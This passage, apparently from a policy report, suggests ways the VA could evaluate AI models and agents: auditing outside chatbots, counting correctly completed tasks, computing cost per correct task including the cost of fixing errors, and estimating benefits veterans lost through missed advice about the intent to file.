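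VA could put the same questions to ChatGPT and other outside assistants every month, without needing their makers' permission. If all of them missed the same condition, VA's page would be the most likely cause. If only one did, VA could send the example to that assistant's maker. Publishing the results would also give AI companies a reason to compete for better results.

When agents do tasks, VA should count how many they do correctly, not just how many they complete. On VA's dashboard, an address update counts as complete even if the new address is wrong. VA could ask a random sample of veterans a week later whether the saved details were right. If VA gave agents their own form of sign-in, it could also compare veterans who used an agent with those who didn't.

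Cost per task matters because Schwartz still had no figure for what AI would cost. The calculation should include the cost of putting mistakes right:

cost per correct task = (running cost + cost of fixing errors) ÷ tasks done correctly

In an invented example, a chatbot handles 10,000 requests in a month for $5,000 and gets 6,000 of them right, which works out to about 83 cents per correct task. If 500 of the wrong answers each lead to a phone call that costs VA $20, the total rises to $15,000 and the cost per correct task to $2.50. The tool might still be cheaper than the phone line, but by much less than it would be at 83 cents. Neither figure includes the harm that wrong answers do to veterans.

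VA could estimate some of that loss from records it probably already has. For each paper disability claim, it could check whether the veteran had sent an intent to file. It could then ask a sample of those who hadn't whether they knew about it, where they had looked for advice, and how long they had spent collecting evidence. Multiplying those months by the monthly rates VA eventually awarded would give an estimate of how much money veterans lost because an AI tool, a friend or VA's own page hadn't mentioned the intent to file.
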